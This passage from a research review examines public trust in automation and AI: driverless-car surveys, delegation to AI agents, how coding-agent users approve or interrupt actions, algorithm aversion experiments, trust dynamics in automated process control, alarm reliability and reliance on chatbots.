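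Neither understanding what a driverless car is nor living near driverless taxis seems to be enough to reassure people. JD Power (2026) surveyed 2,898 American vehicle owners in April 2026. Pavlov reports in *Self-driving cars are clearer than ever, but Americans still won't get in* that 58 percent of Americans could correctly define full automation, up from 43 percent two years earlier, but their confidence in it had not changed. Waymo has driven 67 million miles in Los Angeles, yet most of the 1,280 county residents in *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) doubted that such services were safe, and only 5 percent had recently used one.

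YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?* found that most Londoners were uncomfortable with the cars but tended to believe they would one day be as safe as human-driven ones. Waymo's cars had already passed that standard in the American cities where they operate, so better information might reassure some of these people.

Safer machines would probably not reassure everyone. hi-tech.ua's *Robotaxis still not mainstream* describes a March 2026 survey of 2,081 people in the United States, in which 26 percent would not consider using a robotaxi under any circumstances. Trust remained limited even when respondents imagined completely safe cars. People may also doubt safety figures that come from the company selling the rides.

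### AI decisions before and after ChatGPT

In Switzerland, the wish for human control grew as AI became more capable and better known. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* compares a survey of 1,514 adults in early 2022 with one of 1,488 adults in the summer of 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys, in November 2022. Respondents chose the best way to make each of seven decisions, such as identifying fake news, granting a loan, diagnosing a patient and releasing a prisoner. The table gives the average across all seven, excluding the few who answered "I don't know".

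| Preferred arrangement | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides alone | 7.9% | 6.7% |
| AI decides, a human checks and can intervene | 30.0% | 26.1% |
| Human decides, AI advises | 42.1% | 40.6% |
| Human decides without AI | 18.0% | 25.5% |

Few people wanted AI to decide alone even in 2022, so the rise in support for human-only decisions came mostly from a fall in support for combining humans and AI. In 2023, about 40 percent wanted only humans involved in high-stakes decisions such as releasing a prisoner. Acceptance of AI stayed fairly stable among people with university degrees but fell among those with less education.

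It is unclear whether ChatGPT caused the change. News coverage and political debate about AI also increased, and the researchers had no comparison group unaffected by the boom. By the second survey, 45 percent of respondents had tried ChatGPT, but the questions did not describe how accurate the AI was at each decision. That survey is also now more than three years old. The results are evidence that people can become more cautious as AI spreads, but weaker evidence that they would reject a machine they knew to be better.

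### Delegating tasks to AI agents

Other surveys ask how much of a task people would hand over. Lubars and Tan (2019), in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, collected about 1,000 responses on 100 tasks from Americans on Mechanical Turk. Each respondent considered one task and chose whether a person should do it alone, a person should lead with help from AI, AI should lead with help from a person, or AI should do it alone. The most common choice was for a person to lead with help from AI. Respondents seldom chose full automation, and on average they did not prefer it for any of the 100 tasks.

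That last result is less sweeping than it sounds. Lubars and Tan scored the four choices from 1 to 4, with 4 for full automation, and counted people as favoring full automation of a task only if its average score was at least 3.5. Each average came from about five responses. If three people chose full automation and two wanted a person to lead (a score of 2), the average would be 3.2, and the task would not count even though most people wanted it fully automated.

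Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI. Each person considered nine of 45 tasks and said how much of each they would want an AI agent to do if it could do the whole task. People wanted to hand over the entire task in 15 percent of responses and none of it in 16 percent. Communication tasks had the highest share of responses handing over everything, at 25 percent, while mental health and emotional support had the highest share handing over nothing, at 32 percent.

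The 15 percent figure for full automation does not necessarily show that opinion has shifted since 2019, when few people chose that option. The surveys used different tasks and answer options, and 62 percent of Wheeler and colleagues' respondents had a positive view of AI. The later survey also asked how much of the work AI should do, not who should supervise it, and someone who hands over an entire task may still want to approve the result.

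People who had already used AI for a task wanted to automate slightly more of it, by 0.16 points on a scale from 0 to 4 after the researchers allowed for trust and other factors. Each extra point of trust on a five-point scale went with a larger increase, of 0.47 points. Lubars and Tan had also found that trust was the factor most closely related to delegation. As with taxis, people who tried AI for a task may already have wanted to delegate it.

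Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often want "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work but a person stays involved or keeps the final say. One participant wanted an agent to find appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". The written answers only partly support this conclusion. Of 2,156 answers, 66 percent included a request for help or collaboration and 48 percent included a request for the AI to carry out the task itself, but only 8.8 percent included an explicit request to review, approve or override its decisions. Some people may have taken their final say for granted, since the question was about how the AI should do the task.

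### How people supervise coding agents

Records of real use show what people do when their own work is at stake. By default, Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, asks users to approve each action, which puts a human in the loop. Users can instead let it act without asking and interrupt when something looks wrong, which puts them on the loop.

Experienced users choose automatic approval more often, but they also interrupt the agent more often. According to a summary of Anthropic's data on jc-aiwiki, people with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval about 20 percent of the time, while those with at least 750 sessions used it more than 40 percent of the time. Experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9 percent of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5 percent for people with around ten sessions.

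The two trends are compatible, because users who no longer approve actions in advance can stop a bad one only by interrupting. More interruptions may therefore mean that experienced users supervise differently, without wanting more or less control. They may also give the agent harder tasks, in which more can go wrong.

Greater trust is only one possible reason for the shift to automatic approval, as Anthropic's researchers note in the report reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Claude Code starts with manual approval, so some users may simply be learning to set it up as they prefer. Such defaults are common. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found a strong tendency among five commercial agents to rely on frequent requests for the user's approval. A new user's close supervision may therefore reflect the maker's choice as much as the user's.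 People who reach 750 sessions have also liked the tool enough to keep using it, so they may have been more trusting from the start.

Manual approval does not always mean close supervision. Claude Code users approve 93 percent of permission requests, according to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), and 97 percent of requests for single commands, according to *Starting from a 97% Approval Rate* (2026). Most of these requests may be reasonable, but one software practitioner in *Let the Agent Do It?* described clicking through repeated requests without looking closely. Another paid much closer attention to requests to write something.

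These records suggest that people will give up approving each step more readily than surveys about AI decisions imply. But they come from people who chose to use a coding agent, and programmers can often test or undo its work, whereas a crash is irreversible and a wrong decision to stop medical treatment may be too.

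## Why are a machine's errors judged more harshly than a person's?

After watching an algorithm and a person make mistakes, people lose confidence in the algorithm faster, even when its mistakes are smaller. This is partly because they expected a great deal of the algorithm and partly because a human is usually the familiar choice. People often prefer an algorithm to a human if they have not seen it fail. The harsher standard costs people money in experiments, but outside the laboratory there are some good reasons to be stricter with a machine.

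### What happens after people see an algorithm fail

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, ran five experiments in which people bet on forecasts by either a human or a statistical model. In the first, participants acted as business-school admissions officers. They read a real student's application details and predicted the student's performance as a percentile among classmates. The model used the same data to make its own predictions.

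The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group saw 15 of the model's forecasts next to the true results, another made 15 forecasts and saw the results, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus for the next ten students would depend on their own forecasts or the model's. The bonus was a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

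Betting on the model was the better choice in all five experiments. In the student task, people's forecasts had 15 to 29 percent more error than the model's. In a second task, ranking American states by number of departing airline passengers, people's forecasts had 90 to 97 percent more error. Of the 741 participants who saw both the human and the model perform, 83 percent saw the model do better.

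Even so, in all four experiments that varied what participants saw, people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to bet on it than people who had not. The effect was still clear in three of the four among those who had seen the model beat the human. Seeing human errors did not significantly reduce the share of people who bet on the human. The pattern also held when people chose between the model and a stranger's forecasts, so it does not depend on people defending their own work.

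Dietvorst and colleagues expected people to overcome their aversion to AI if it outperformed humans by a large enough margin, but they did not find out how large. In the experiments described in *Understanding Algorithm Aversion*, the aversion disappeared as the AI's reported error decreased or the human's increased.

Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman, in *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*, found that mistakes even non-experts can recognise put people off more than equally large mistakes that are harder to spot. Participants avoided a person who made a blatant mistake much as they avoided an algorithm that made the same one. Some apparent distrust of algorithms may therefore be distrust of anyone or anything that gets something obvious wrong.

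### High expectations

One explanation is that people expect machines to be nearly perfect, so any error shocks them. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) credits Dzindolet and colleagues (2002) with finding that people often expect this of algorithms. Madhavan and Wiegmann developed the idea in a 2007 review that compared trust in automation with trust in people.

The airline task partly supports this explanation. In the larger of the two airline experiments, people who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, when it actually got about 6 right. Those who had seen it perform expected about 15. But people also overestimated themselves, expecting to rank 17 states exactly right when they actually got about 2. This estimate also fell by half once they had seen their results.

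High expectations can explain why confidence in the model fell so far, but not why people then bet on their own forecasts. Those who had seen both forecasters still expected the model to be exactly right nearly twice as often as they would be.

A related belief is that people learn from their mistakes and machines do not. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants rated humans as better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. In one experiment, all 206 participants practised on 15 students and saw the true result each time, yet their average error barely fell, from 29.1 percentiles in practice to 28.6 in the paid round. However, Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found that people trust an algorithm more when they see its errors as a chance for it to learn.

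### The chance of a perfect forecast

Dietvorst and Bharti (2020) proposed an explanation that does not depend on prejudice against machines. In *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, which reports nine studies with 4,820 participants, they argue that people have "diminishing sensitivity" to error, meaning that the difference between a perfect forecast and one that misses by 2 feels larger than the difference between misses of 10 and 12.

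If people's displeasure grows more slowly as errors get larger, they can prefer an erratic forecaster to a consistent one. Suppose the displeasure a miss causes equals the square root of its size. An algorithm that always misses by 4 causes a displeasure of 2 each time. A human who is perfect half the time and misses by 9 the other half causes an average displeasure of 1.5. Someone with these preferences would choose the human, even though the human's average miss is larger, at 4.5.

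Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* describes experiments by Dietvorst and Bharti on how people choose between forecasts. When participants chose between two models that did equally well on average, they preferred the one that was more likely to be exactly or almost exactly right, despite its greater risk of a bad miss. Dislike of machines cannot explain this choice, because both options were models. In other experiments, participants chose between their own forecasts and those of an algorithm that always used the best possible strategy. As the researchers made the outcome harder to predict, participants increasingly chose their own forecasts, even when they recognised that the algorithm was better on average.

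In another study described by Chicago Booth, people kept their own forecasts after learning that the algorithm usually fell short of their performance goal, even though they believed it would outperform them. They were comparing the algorithm with their goal instead of with their own forecasts. Someone could make the same mistake by rejecting a self-driving car because it still crashes, without considering how often they would crash when driving.

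The evidence for this explanation is good, but the explanation applies only where people think a human is more likely than a machine to be perfect. In the 2015 airline experiment, participants thought the model was more likely to be perfect, and seeing it err still made them less willing to use it.

### The wish to be treated as an individual

People may also think a machine doesn't account for what is unique about them. In experiments, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) found that people were less willing to accept medical care from a computer than from an equally accurate human, and attributed this to a fear that the computer would not account for their particular circumstances. The resistance appeared only when the two were equally accurate, since patients who are told that the computer makes fewer mistakes have a reason to choose it despite this fear.

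This explanation fits medicine and hiring better than forecasting in general. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants thought humans were better than the model at treating each student as an individual, but they didn't see the same advantage when the task was about American states. They avoided the model in both tasks, so a wish for individual treatment cannot be the whole reason.

### Betrayal by a protective device

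Harm can seem worse when it comes from something that was supposed to prevent it. Koehler and Gershoff (2003) found that many people would accept a less protective airbag to avoid a tiny risk that the airbag itself would kill them. Suppose that 200 of every 10,000 people in serious crashes die with the less protective airbag. With the more protective one, 100 die from the crash and one from the force of the airbag, so it saves 99 more lives.

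A self-driving car that kills its passenger resembles the second airbag, so betrayal could help explain the outrage after such a crash. However, the best direct comparison of humans and algorithms, *Till Tech Do Us Part* (Kormylo, Adjerid and colleagues, 2025), found the reverse. It used an experimental financial market in which human and algorithmic advisers carried the same risk of betrayal. Fear of betrayal made people less willing to delegate to the human, which lowered their later earnings by 20 percent, but it had no such effect with the algorithm. Losing money to an adviser is different from dying in a car, so betrayal may still explain reactions to safety devices, but it is a poor explanation for distrust of algorithms in general.

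### Moral objections

Some people think a machine should not make certain decisions at all. Across nine studies, Bigman and Gray (2018) found that people disliked machines making moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and war. This dislike was related to a belief that machines cannot fully think or feel, and it persisted even when the decisions turned out well. Limiting the machine to advice, or describing it as more expert, reduced the dislike but did not eliminate it.

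Moral objections explain why someone would refuse a machine that never fails, such as an AI priest. They explain much less about why someone would refuse a machine's forecasts of airline passenger numbers, where nobody's rights or life are at stake. Even in war, where moral objections should be strongest, most respondents in Rosendorf and colleagues' study chose an autonomous drone over a piloted one once it was slightly more accurate.

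### Familiarity

A mistake may also seem worse when it comes from the less common way of making a decision. Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, tested this with 594 Americans who read about a fictional college. A state commission gave the college's admissions officer or algorithm 100 old applications, including 30 from students who had failed to graduate. The officer or algorithm missed 16 of the 30. The researchers told some participants that colleges normally used human officers for this job and others that they normally used algorithms. The researchers described the usual method as ten years old, widespread and essential to the college.

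Participants then rated how serious the errors were and how concerned they felt. The table gives the average of the two ratings, from 1 to 6.

| Usual method | Human made the errors | Algorithm made the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.23 | 5.01 |
| Algorithm | 4.60 | 4.91 |

Describing the algorithm as the usual method reduced the gap between ratings of the human and the algorithm from 0.78 to 0.31 points, mostly because people rated the human more harshly rather than the algorithm more leniently. Across this study and a second one about testing loudspeakers, the description had an especially strong effect on which method people recommended for the future. When algorithms were described as the usual method, people could be biased against the human who had erred.

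This evidence is unusually direct because the errors were identical and only the descriptions changed. It suggests that people will judge machines less harshly in jobs where machines have become normal. But the description combined age, popularity and importance to the college, so the experiment cannot show which mattered most. Some of the gap also remained, and the other explanations may account for it.

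### When people prefer the algorithm

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found in *Algorithm appreciation* that people often trust algorithms more than they trust other people. Participants made an estimate, received advice and could then revise the estimate. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the advice. Someone who first guesses 140 pounds, hears 160 and changes the guess to 150 has moved halfway, which gives the advice a weight of 0.5.

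In one experiment, 202 people estimated a man's weight from a photograph. Everyone received the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound below his actual weight. People relied on it more when they thought it came from an algorithm (an average weighting of 0.45) than when they thought it came from other people (0.30). The same pattern appeared when people predicted the popularity of songs (0.37 and 0.21) and whether two strangers would like each other (0.38 and 0.26). Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict this last result, and on average the researchers expected people to prefer the human advice.

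Two differences in design explain most of the apparent conflict between the Logg and Dietvorst studies. The first is whether people had seen the algorithm fail. Logg and colleagues gave participants no feedback on accuracy, and in Dietvorst and colleagues' 2015 experiments, people who had seen no forecasts either preferred the model or were roughly indifferent.

The second difference is whether the alternative to the algorithm is another person's judgment or one's own. Logg and colleagues repeated the airline task without showing anyone past forecasts. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88 percent bet on the algorithm, compared with 66 percent when it was their own. People's inflated view of their own skill therefore accounts for some of the resistance. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) found that people use an algorithm more readily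 if they can adjust its forecasts slightly, and this inflated view may help explain why.

Some studies count people's confidence in their own judgment as algorithm aversion. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports "algorithm aversion" rates of 45.1 percent among the American public and 44.4 percent at the United States Military Academy at West Point. These figures count people who rejected correct advice, which someone can do because they trust themselves, even if they have no aversion to algorithms.

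Expertise can strengthen the tendency to discount an algorithm's advice. Logg and colleagues compared 70 national security professionals with 301 members of the public on several estimates and forecasts. The professionals gave little weight to advice from any source, so their forecasts were less accurate than the public's when the advice came from an algorithm.

### The balance across many studies

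Two large reviews from 2025 suggest that people neither favour nor resist AI as a general rule. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (Qin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) combined 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. People preferred AI, by 0.27 standard deviations, when they thought it was more capable than a human and saw no need for personal treatment. Otherwise they preferred humans, by 0.50 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random rating of the AI would be higher than a random rating of the human about 58 percent of the time in the first case and 36 percent in the second. According to MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025), people tend to favour AI for detecting fraud and resist it for therapy, job interviews and medical diagnoses.

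The other review, *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), covers two decades of experiments, with 440 results from 76,142 participants. It found an average preference against AI of 0.21 standard deviations. This preference shrank towards zero in the most recent years and was weaker in more realistic experiments. Reactions were more negative in transport and public safety than in business, which fits the continuing unease about driverless cars.

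Qin and colleagues' review found a stronger preference for AI when it had a physical body, but the other review found that people reacted most negatively to robots. Both reviews' averages also cover attitudes to AI in general, so they cannot show whether people have become more forgiving of its errors.

### Is the harsher standard a bias?

Judging machines more harshly is a bias if it leads people to draw worse conclusions from their evidence. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants were biased in this sense. In the larger airline experiment, participants estimated how many ranks each forecaster would be off by on average.

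| Forecaster | Estimate from people who had seen neither | Estimate from people who had seen both | Actual average miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 5.1 | 6.5 | 4.4 |
| Participant | 8.1 | 8.3 | 8.3 |

After seeing ten rounds of evidence, people judged their own accuracy correctly but judged the model's less accurately than people who had seen no evidence. This mistake cost them money, since betting on the model would have earned an average of 49 cents, compared with 30 cents for betting on themselves.

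But most of the reasons for caution about real machines did not apply in the experiment. The participants saw true results from a neutral source, and the most they could lose was a one-dollar bonus. When more is at stake, at least four differences between people and machines can justify holding machines to a stricter standard.

One reason is that every copy of a machine has the same faults. If 10,000 drivers each have an independent 1 percent chance of crashing on an icy day, about 100 of them will crash. Now suppose 10,000 cars run the same software, and each icy day has a 1 percent chance of bringing conditions that make every car crash. The average is still 100 crashes per icy day, but most icy days have none and about one in 100 has 10,000, far more than hospitals could handle. One car's crash is therefore stronger evidence about the rest of the fleet than one driver's crash is about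 other drivers. On the other hand, engineers who find the fault can repair every copy. A better track record addresses this concern only if it includes the conditions that trigger the fault, since a fleet could easily get through 50 icy days before they occur.

Rare failures are also hard to measure. If human drivers cause one death per 100 million miles, a fleet that is exactly as dangerous has about a 5 percent chance of driving 300 million miles without a death. Driving that far without a death would therefore only just support the claim that the fleet is safer. Waymo's 271 million miles are enough to compare injuries but not deaths. A longer record addresses this problem, although major software changes make the older miles less informative.

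Companies often report the results of their own machines, and they have an interest in making the machines look good. More results from the same company do little to ease this concern. Independent checks, public data, and legally required crash reports like those behind Waymo's record do more.

Finally, people can question a human and punish one who was careless. This contrast with machines is weaker than it seems, because judges and recruiters often make decisions without explaining them, as Bonezzi (2022) points out. Still, a court can order a doctor to testify, and a medical board can withdraw the doctor's licence. A machine's better track record cannot replace this, because a patient with a wrong diagnosis may want an explanation however rare such errors are. One argument for punishment is that the threat makes people careful, but this argument is weaker if the machine already makes fewer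 mistakes than people who face that threat. Accountability may also matter less to the public than to lawyers, since Rosendorf and colleagues' respondents were no more willing to choose the autonomous drone when they heard that officers would answer for unlawful deaths.

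## How do people rely on automation they know to be imperfect?

People usually rely less on a machine after they see it fail, and more once it works again. How much they adjust depends on their confidence in their own ability, their other tasks, and the kind of mistake the machine makes. They sometimes keep following a machine that makes their results worse. Ignoring a fairly accurate machine can also be reasonable.

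### The pasteurization experiments

Bonnie Muir, John Lee and Neville Moray ran the best-known experiments on this question with a computer simulation of a plant that pasteurizes milk. Jieun Lee rebuilt Muir and Moray's version and describes it in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020). Raw milk collects in a vat, and a pump sends it through a heater. Milk that comes out at 70 to 85 degrees Celsius goes to the output vat. Hotter milk burns and goes to waste, while cooler milk returns to the first vat. The operator tries to pasteurize as much milk as possible without emptying the first vat, which would shut the plant down. The operator can set the pump's speed manually or leave it to an automatic controller.

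In the rebuilt plant, the pump either worked correctly, ran 10 percent faster than it should, or varied randomly around the right speed. The display of the pump's speed was either accurate or wrong in one of the same two ways. Every participant ran the plant with all nine combinations of pump and display.

Muir and Moray (1996) reported that operators based their trust mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence reduced trust, even if it had no effect on the plant's performance. Distrust of one function of a component spread to its other function, but not to separate components. Operators used the automation when they trusted it and did the job by hand when they didn't.

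Lee and Moray worked out how quickly trust falls and recovers. Operators rated their trust from 1 to 10 while faults made the equipment depart from their settings by about 15 to 35 percent. Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, give the equation that Lee and Moray fitted to these ratings in 1992:

trust = 0.570 × previous trust − 0.740 × fault + 0.296 × previous fault + 0.062 × performance − 0.013 × previous performance

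"Previous" means the trial before. Performance is a percentage of the best possible result. The fault score is 1, 2, 3 or 4 for faults of 15, 20, 30 or 35 percent, and 0 if there is no fault.

If a 35 percent fault occurs in a single trial and performance holds steady, trust falls by 3.0 points in that trial. It is still 0.5 points below normal in the next trial and 0.3 points below in the one after. If the fault continues, trust is 3.0 points below normal in the first trial, 3.5 in the second and 3.8 in the third, and it levels off at about 4.1 points below. A fault that also lowers performance by 10 percentage points reduces trust by another 0.6 points in the first trial.

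According to Jieun Lee, trust in the experiment was lowest when a fault first appeared and then partly recovered, even if the fault continued. The equation allows for such a recovery if performance improves, since a lasting gain of 10 percentage points eventually adds about 1.1 points of trust. Operators may therefore have regained some trust as they learned to work around the fault.

Raeth and Reising report that adding older trials to the equation did not improve its fit. The previous trust rating already reflects what happened earlier, so this result does not show that operators forgot those trials. The fault scores are a weaker part of the equation because they give the step from 20 to 30 percent no more weight than the step from 15 to 20 percent.

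The exact numbers may also not apply to people today. In Jieun Lee's repetitions of Muir and Moray's experiment, faults had a fairly small effect on trust, and participants used the automatic pump more than the original operators had. Lee attributes the greater use to how common automation has become since the 1980s. But the first repetition had only 12 participants, all male students in Japan, so culture or chance could also explain the difference.

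### Trust and self-confidence

Operators weigh their trust in a machine against their confidence in themselves. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (John Lee, 1992) reports four experiments in which operators of a simulated pasteurization plant rated their trust in the automatic controllers and their confidence in their own manual control. The main result, which Lee and Moray published in 1994, was that operators tended to choose manual control when their self-confidence exceeded their trust, and automatic control when their trust was higher.

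For example, an operator who rates the automation at 6 and their own ability at 8 would probably run the plant by hand. If the manual controls then develop a fault and the operator's self-confidence drops to 4, they should switch to the automation, even though they trust it no more than before.

A model based on trust, self-confidence and each operator's bias towards one kind of control explained between 60.9 and 86.5 percent of the variation in how much operators used the three automatic controllers. Patton and Wickens found a much weaker connection, with a low average correlation between trust and use. One reason for the difference is that Lee followed the same operators as their trust rose and fell, while the correlations compare different people, who may use a rating scale differently. Another is that the operators' biases account for some of the variation that the model explained. In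 a further experiment, these biases matched the operators' general attitudes towards automation.

Operators were much more willing to give up on failing automation than on their own failing manual control. Lee and Moray (1992), in *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process*, found that operators switched to manual control when faults made automatic control impossible. But when a disturbance interfered with manual control, very few switched to the automation, and some continued by hand until the plant failed catastrophically. Switching on the automation took no more keystrokes than giving a manual command, so effort does not explain their persistence. They may have preferred to be in control or kept believing that their next command would solve the problem.

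### The 70 percent crossover

Wickens and Dixon (2007), in *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, estimated how reliable an aid that judges the state of the world, such as an alarm, must be to be worth having. They collected 20 studies that compared people's performance with and without an imperfect aid, and fitted a line to the resulting 35 data points to relate each aid's reliability to its benefit. The line crossed zero benefit near 70 percent reliability, which means that, on average, people did better with an aid than without one if its reliability was above that level, and worse if it was below.

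A bad aid does harm only if people follow it. Suppose a person working alone is right in 80 of 100 cases and the aid is right in 60. The person still gets 80 right if they ignore the aid, but about 70 if they follow it in a randomly chosen half of the cases.

Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (2007), note that people may keep depending on an aid that is less than about 75 percent reliable, even when they would do better to ignore it. Often this is because they have other work to do, and even a poor aid frees some of the attention they would spend checking everything themselves. In Schuler's experiments (*Navigating Imperfect Automation*, 2024), participants looked for threats in images while keeping a moving target on course, and they accepted less accuracy on the images so that they could concentrate on the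 target. Wickens and Dixon also found that an aid's reliability affected performance more when people had a heavy workload. An aid that is less than about 75 percent reliable may therefore harm the task it is meant for but still help people with their work as a whole.

People may also not realise how bad the aid is. An aid that is right 60 percent of the time has a one in four chance of being right at least 14 times in its first 20 answers, which would make it look at least 70 percent reliable. In real work, people often don't find out which answers were wrong, so they learn how reliable the aid is even more slowly.

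The 70 percent figure is an average across tasks, and the crossover for any one task depends heavily on how well people do without the aid. A novice who is right 55 percent of the time can gain from an aid that would only mislead an expert who is right 95 percent of the time. The crossover also depends on the number of possible answers, since 70 percent accuracy is not far above chance with two answers but is far above it with ten. And a single percentage doesn't show whether the aid's errors are false alarms or misses, which have different consequences and affect people's behaviour differently.

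### False alarms and misses

Like the collision warning described earlier, an alarm can be right in most cases even though nearly all of its alerts are false. Suppose an alarm checks 100,000 machine parts, of which 100 are faulty. It goes off for 95 percent of the faulty parts and 5 percent of the good ones.

| | Faulty parts | Sound parts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 | 4,995 | 5,090 |
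| No alarm | 5 | 94,905 | 94,910 |

The alarm classifies 95 percent of the parts correctly, far above the 70 percent crossover. Yet only 95 of its 5,090 alarms, or about 2 percent, point to a real fault. An inspector who checks every alarm will find one fault in every 54 checks, which takes about nine hours at ten minutes a check. Ignoring the alarm is reasonable if a missed fault matters less than nine hours of the inspector's time, as it might in a cheap toy, but not if it could bring down an aircraft.

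Even this alarm provides useful information. A part that sets it off is about 19 times as likely to be faulty as the average part, and one that doesn't is almost certainly sound. The main problem is that faults are rare. If one part in ten were faulty, 68 percent of the same device's alarms would be correct.

False alarms and misses affect people differently. After many false alarms, people respond to alarms more slowly or ignore them, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. After many misses, they stop assuming that no alarm means no problem and watch for problems themselves, which leaves less attention for other work. Designers usually make alarms sensitive because they assume a miss does more harm than a false alarm. As a result, according to Wickens and Colcombe, well over half the alarms may be false in some systems that warn air traffic controllers of possible collisions.

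Wickens and Colcombe compared the two kinds of error in experiments with student pilots. To simulate flying, the pilots used a joystick to keep a cursor inside a target. At the same time, they watched a small traffic display for aircraft that would come too close, with help from an automatic alert. The basic on-off version of the alert was right for 75 percent of aircraft in both experiments, but its errors differed between the two.

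| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous aircraft missed | 10 of 46 | 4 of 46 |
| False alarms for safe aircraft | 10 of 34 | 16 of 34 |
| Share of alarms that were right | 78% | 72% |
| Share of silences that were right | 71% | 82% |

When the alert gave more false alarms and fewer misses, pilots complied with it less but judged the aircraft more accurately and did better at the flying task. Wickens and Colcombe conclude that some extra false alarms are worth having. That conclusion depends on how common danger was in the experiments. More than half of the aircraft were dangerous, so most alarms were correct even in the second experiment. Pilots who heard 50 false alarms for every real one might well have stopped looking.

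Schuler combined earlier studies and found that the more often an automated system's alarms were right, the more often people acted on them without checking. The same was true of accepting the system's silence as a sign that nothing was wrong. In a later experiment with 125 participants, people adjusted their responses to alarms and to silence separately, and their behaviour moved towards the strategy that Schuler had calculated to be best. The participants received feedback after each case, which makes such learning much easier than in jobs where people discover errors months later or never.

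### Knowledge of AI

People who know a little about AI may rely on it more than those who know nothing or those who know a lot. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested this idea with 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's, based on the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds, they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

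Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it. After advice from the AI, people with the lowest combined score changed their answers an estimated 20 percent of the time. The rate rose to 25 percent for people with middle scores and fell to 16 percent for those with the highest. The researchers compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

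The pattern is weaker evidence of excessive reliance than it seems, because the researchers counted every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. The high end of the curve is also uncertain because few people had high scores. For example, only 25 of the 9,000 people answered both questions about AI correctly.

The researchers also looked at people who had done badly in the practice rounds and who, on the AI's advice, changed a wrong answer to a right one or a right answer to a wrong one. Only about half of these changes were improvements among people who knew least about AI, compared with nearly 70 percent among those who knew most. At least in this group, people who knew more about AI made better choices about when to accept its advice.

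Self-confidence mattered here, as it had in the pasteurization plant. People who got every practice round right changed their answers after 18 percent of the AI's suggestions, compared with more than 25 percent for those who got none right. Telling participants that the AI had been extensively tested, rather than that testing was still under way, raised the rate by less than two percentage points.

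Cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point made better use of that information. In May 2025, 236 of them took the same test for *What is Human in Judgment?*. They changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when the adviser, human or AI, had undergone extensive testing and in 4.6 percent when it had not. In a comparison group of 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or younger and had attended university, the rates were 11.7 and 11.4 percent.

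The cadets also followed wrong advice from the AI less often, in 3.9 percent of the easier rounds with AI advice, compared with 9.0 percent for the comparison group. These percentages understate how often people followed wrong advice when they received it, because the totals include rounds in which the advice was right. When the researchers considered only wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age, sex and skill at the task, they estimated that cadets followed it 8.3 percent of the time and the comparison group 18.2 percent.

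The same paper's rates of rejecting correct advice, mentioned earlier, are probably too high. They are supposed to cover only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. Across five easier rounds each, 236 cadets received AI advice about four-ninths of the time, or in roughly 520 rounds. Advice that is right or wrong at random should contradict people only about half of the time, so the total should be about 260, but the paper reports 516. The total therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. A cadet who was right from the start and kept the answer after the AI agreed may have been counted as rejecting correct advice.

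It is also unclear whether military training made the cadets more careful. They took the test three years after the comparison group, when ChatGPT had made AI far more familiar. They were students at a single American academy, while the others came from nine countries. The researchers did not adjust for either difference. General knowledge of AI did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice once the researchers separated cadets from everyone else.

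### Reliance on chatbots

People may find it harder to judge how far to rely on a chatbot than on an alarm, because a chatbot answers many kinds of question and may be excellent at some and poor at others. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested how people respond when a chatbot is wrong. In three experiments, 1,372 participants worked on reasoning puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. They could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly.

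People consulted the chatbot on more than half of the puzzles. In the first experiment, they were 25 percentage points more accurate than people without a chatbot when the chatbot was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. If people relied on a chatbot to the same degree regardless of its overall reliability, one that was right on more than about 38 percent of these puzzles would raise the average score. That threshold is far below the 70 percent crossover because people often get such puzzles wrong on their own. The same chatbot could lower scores on questions that people usually answer correctly.

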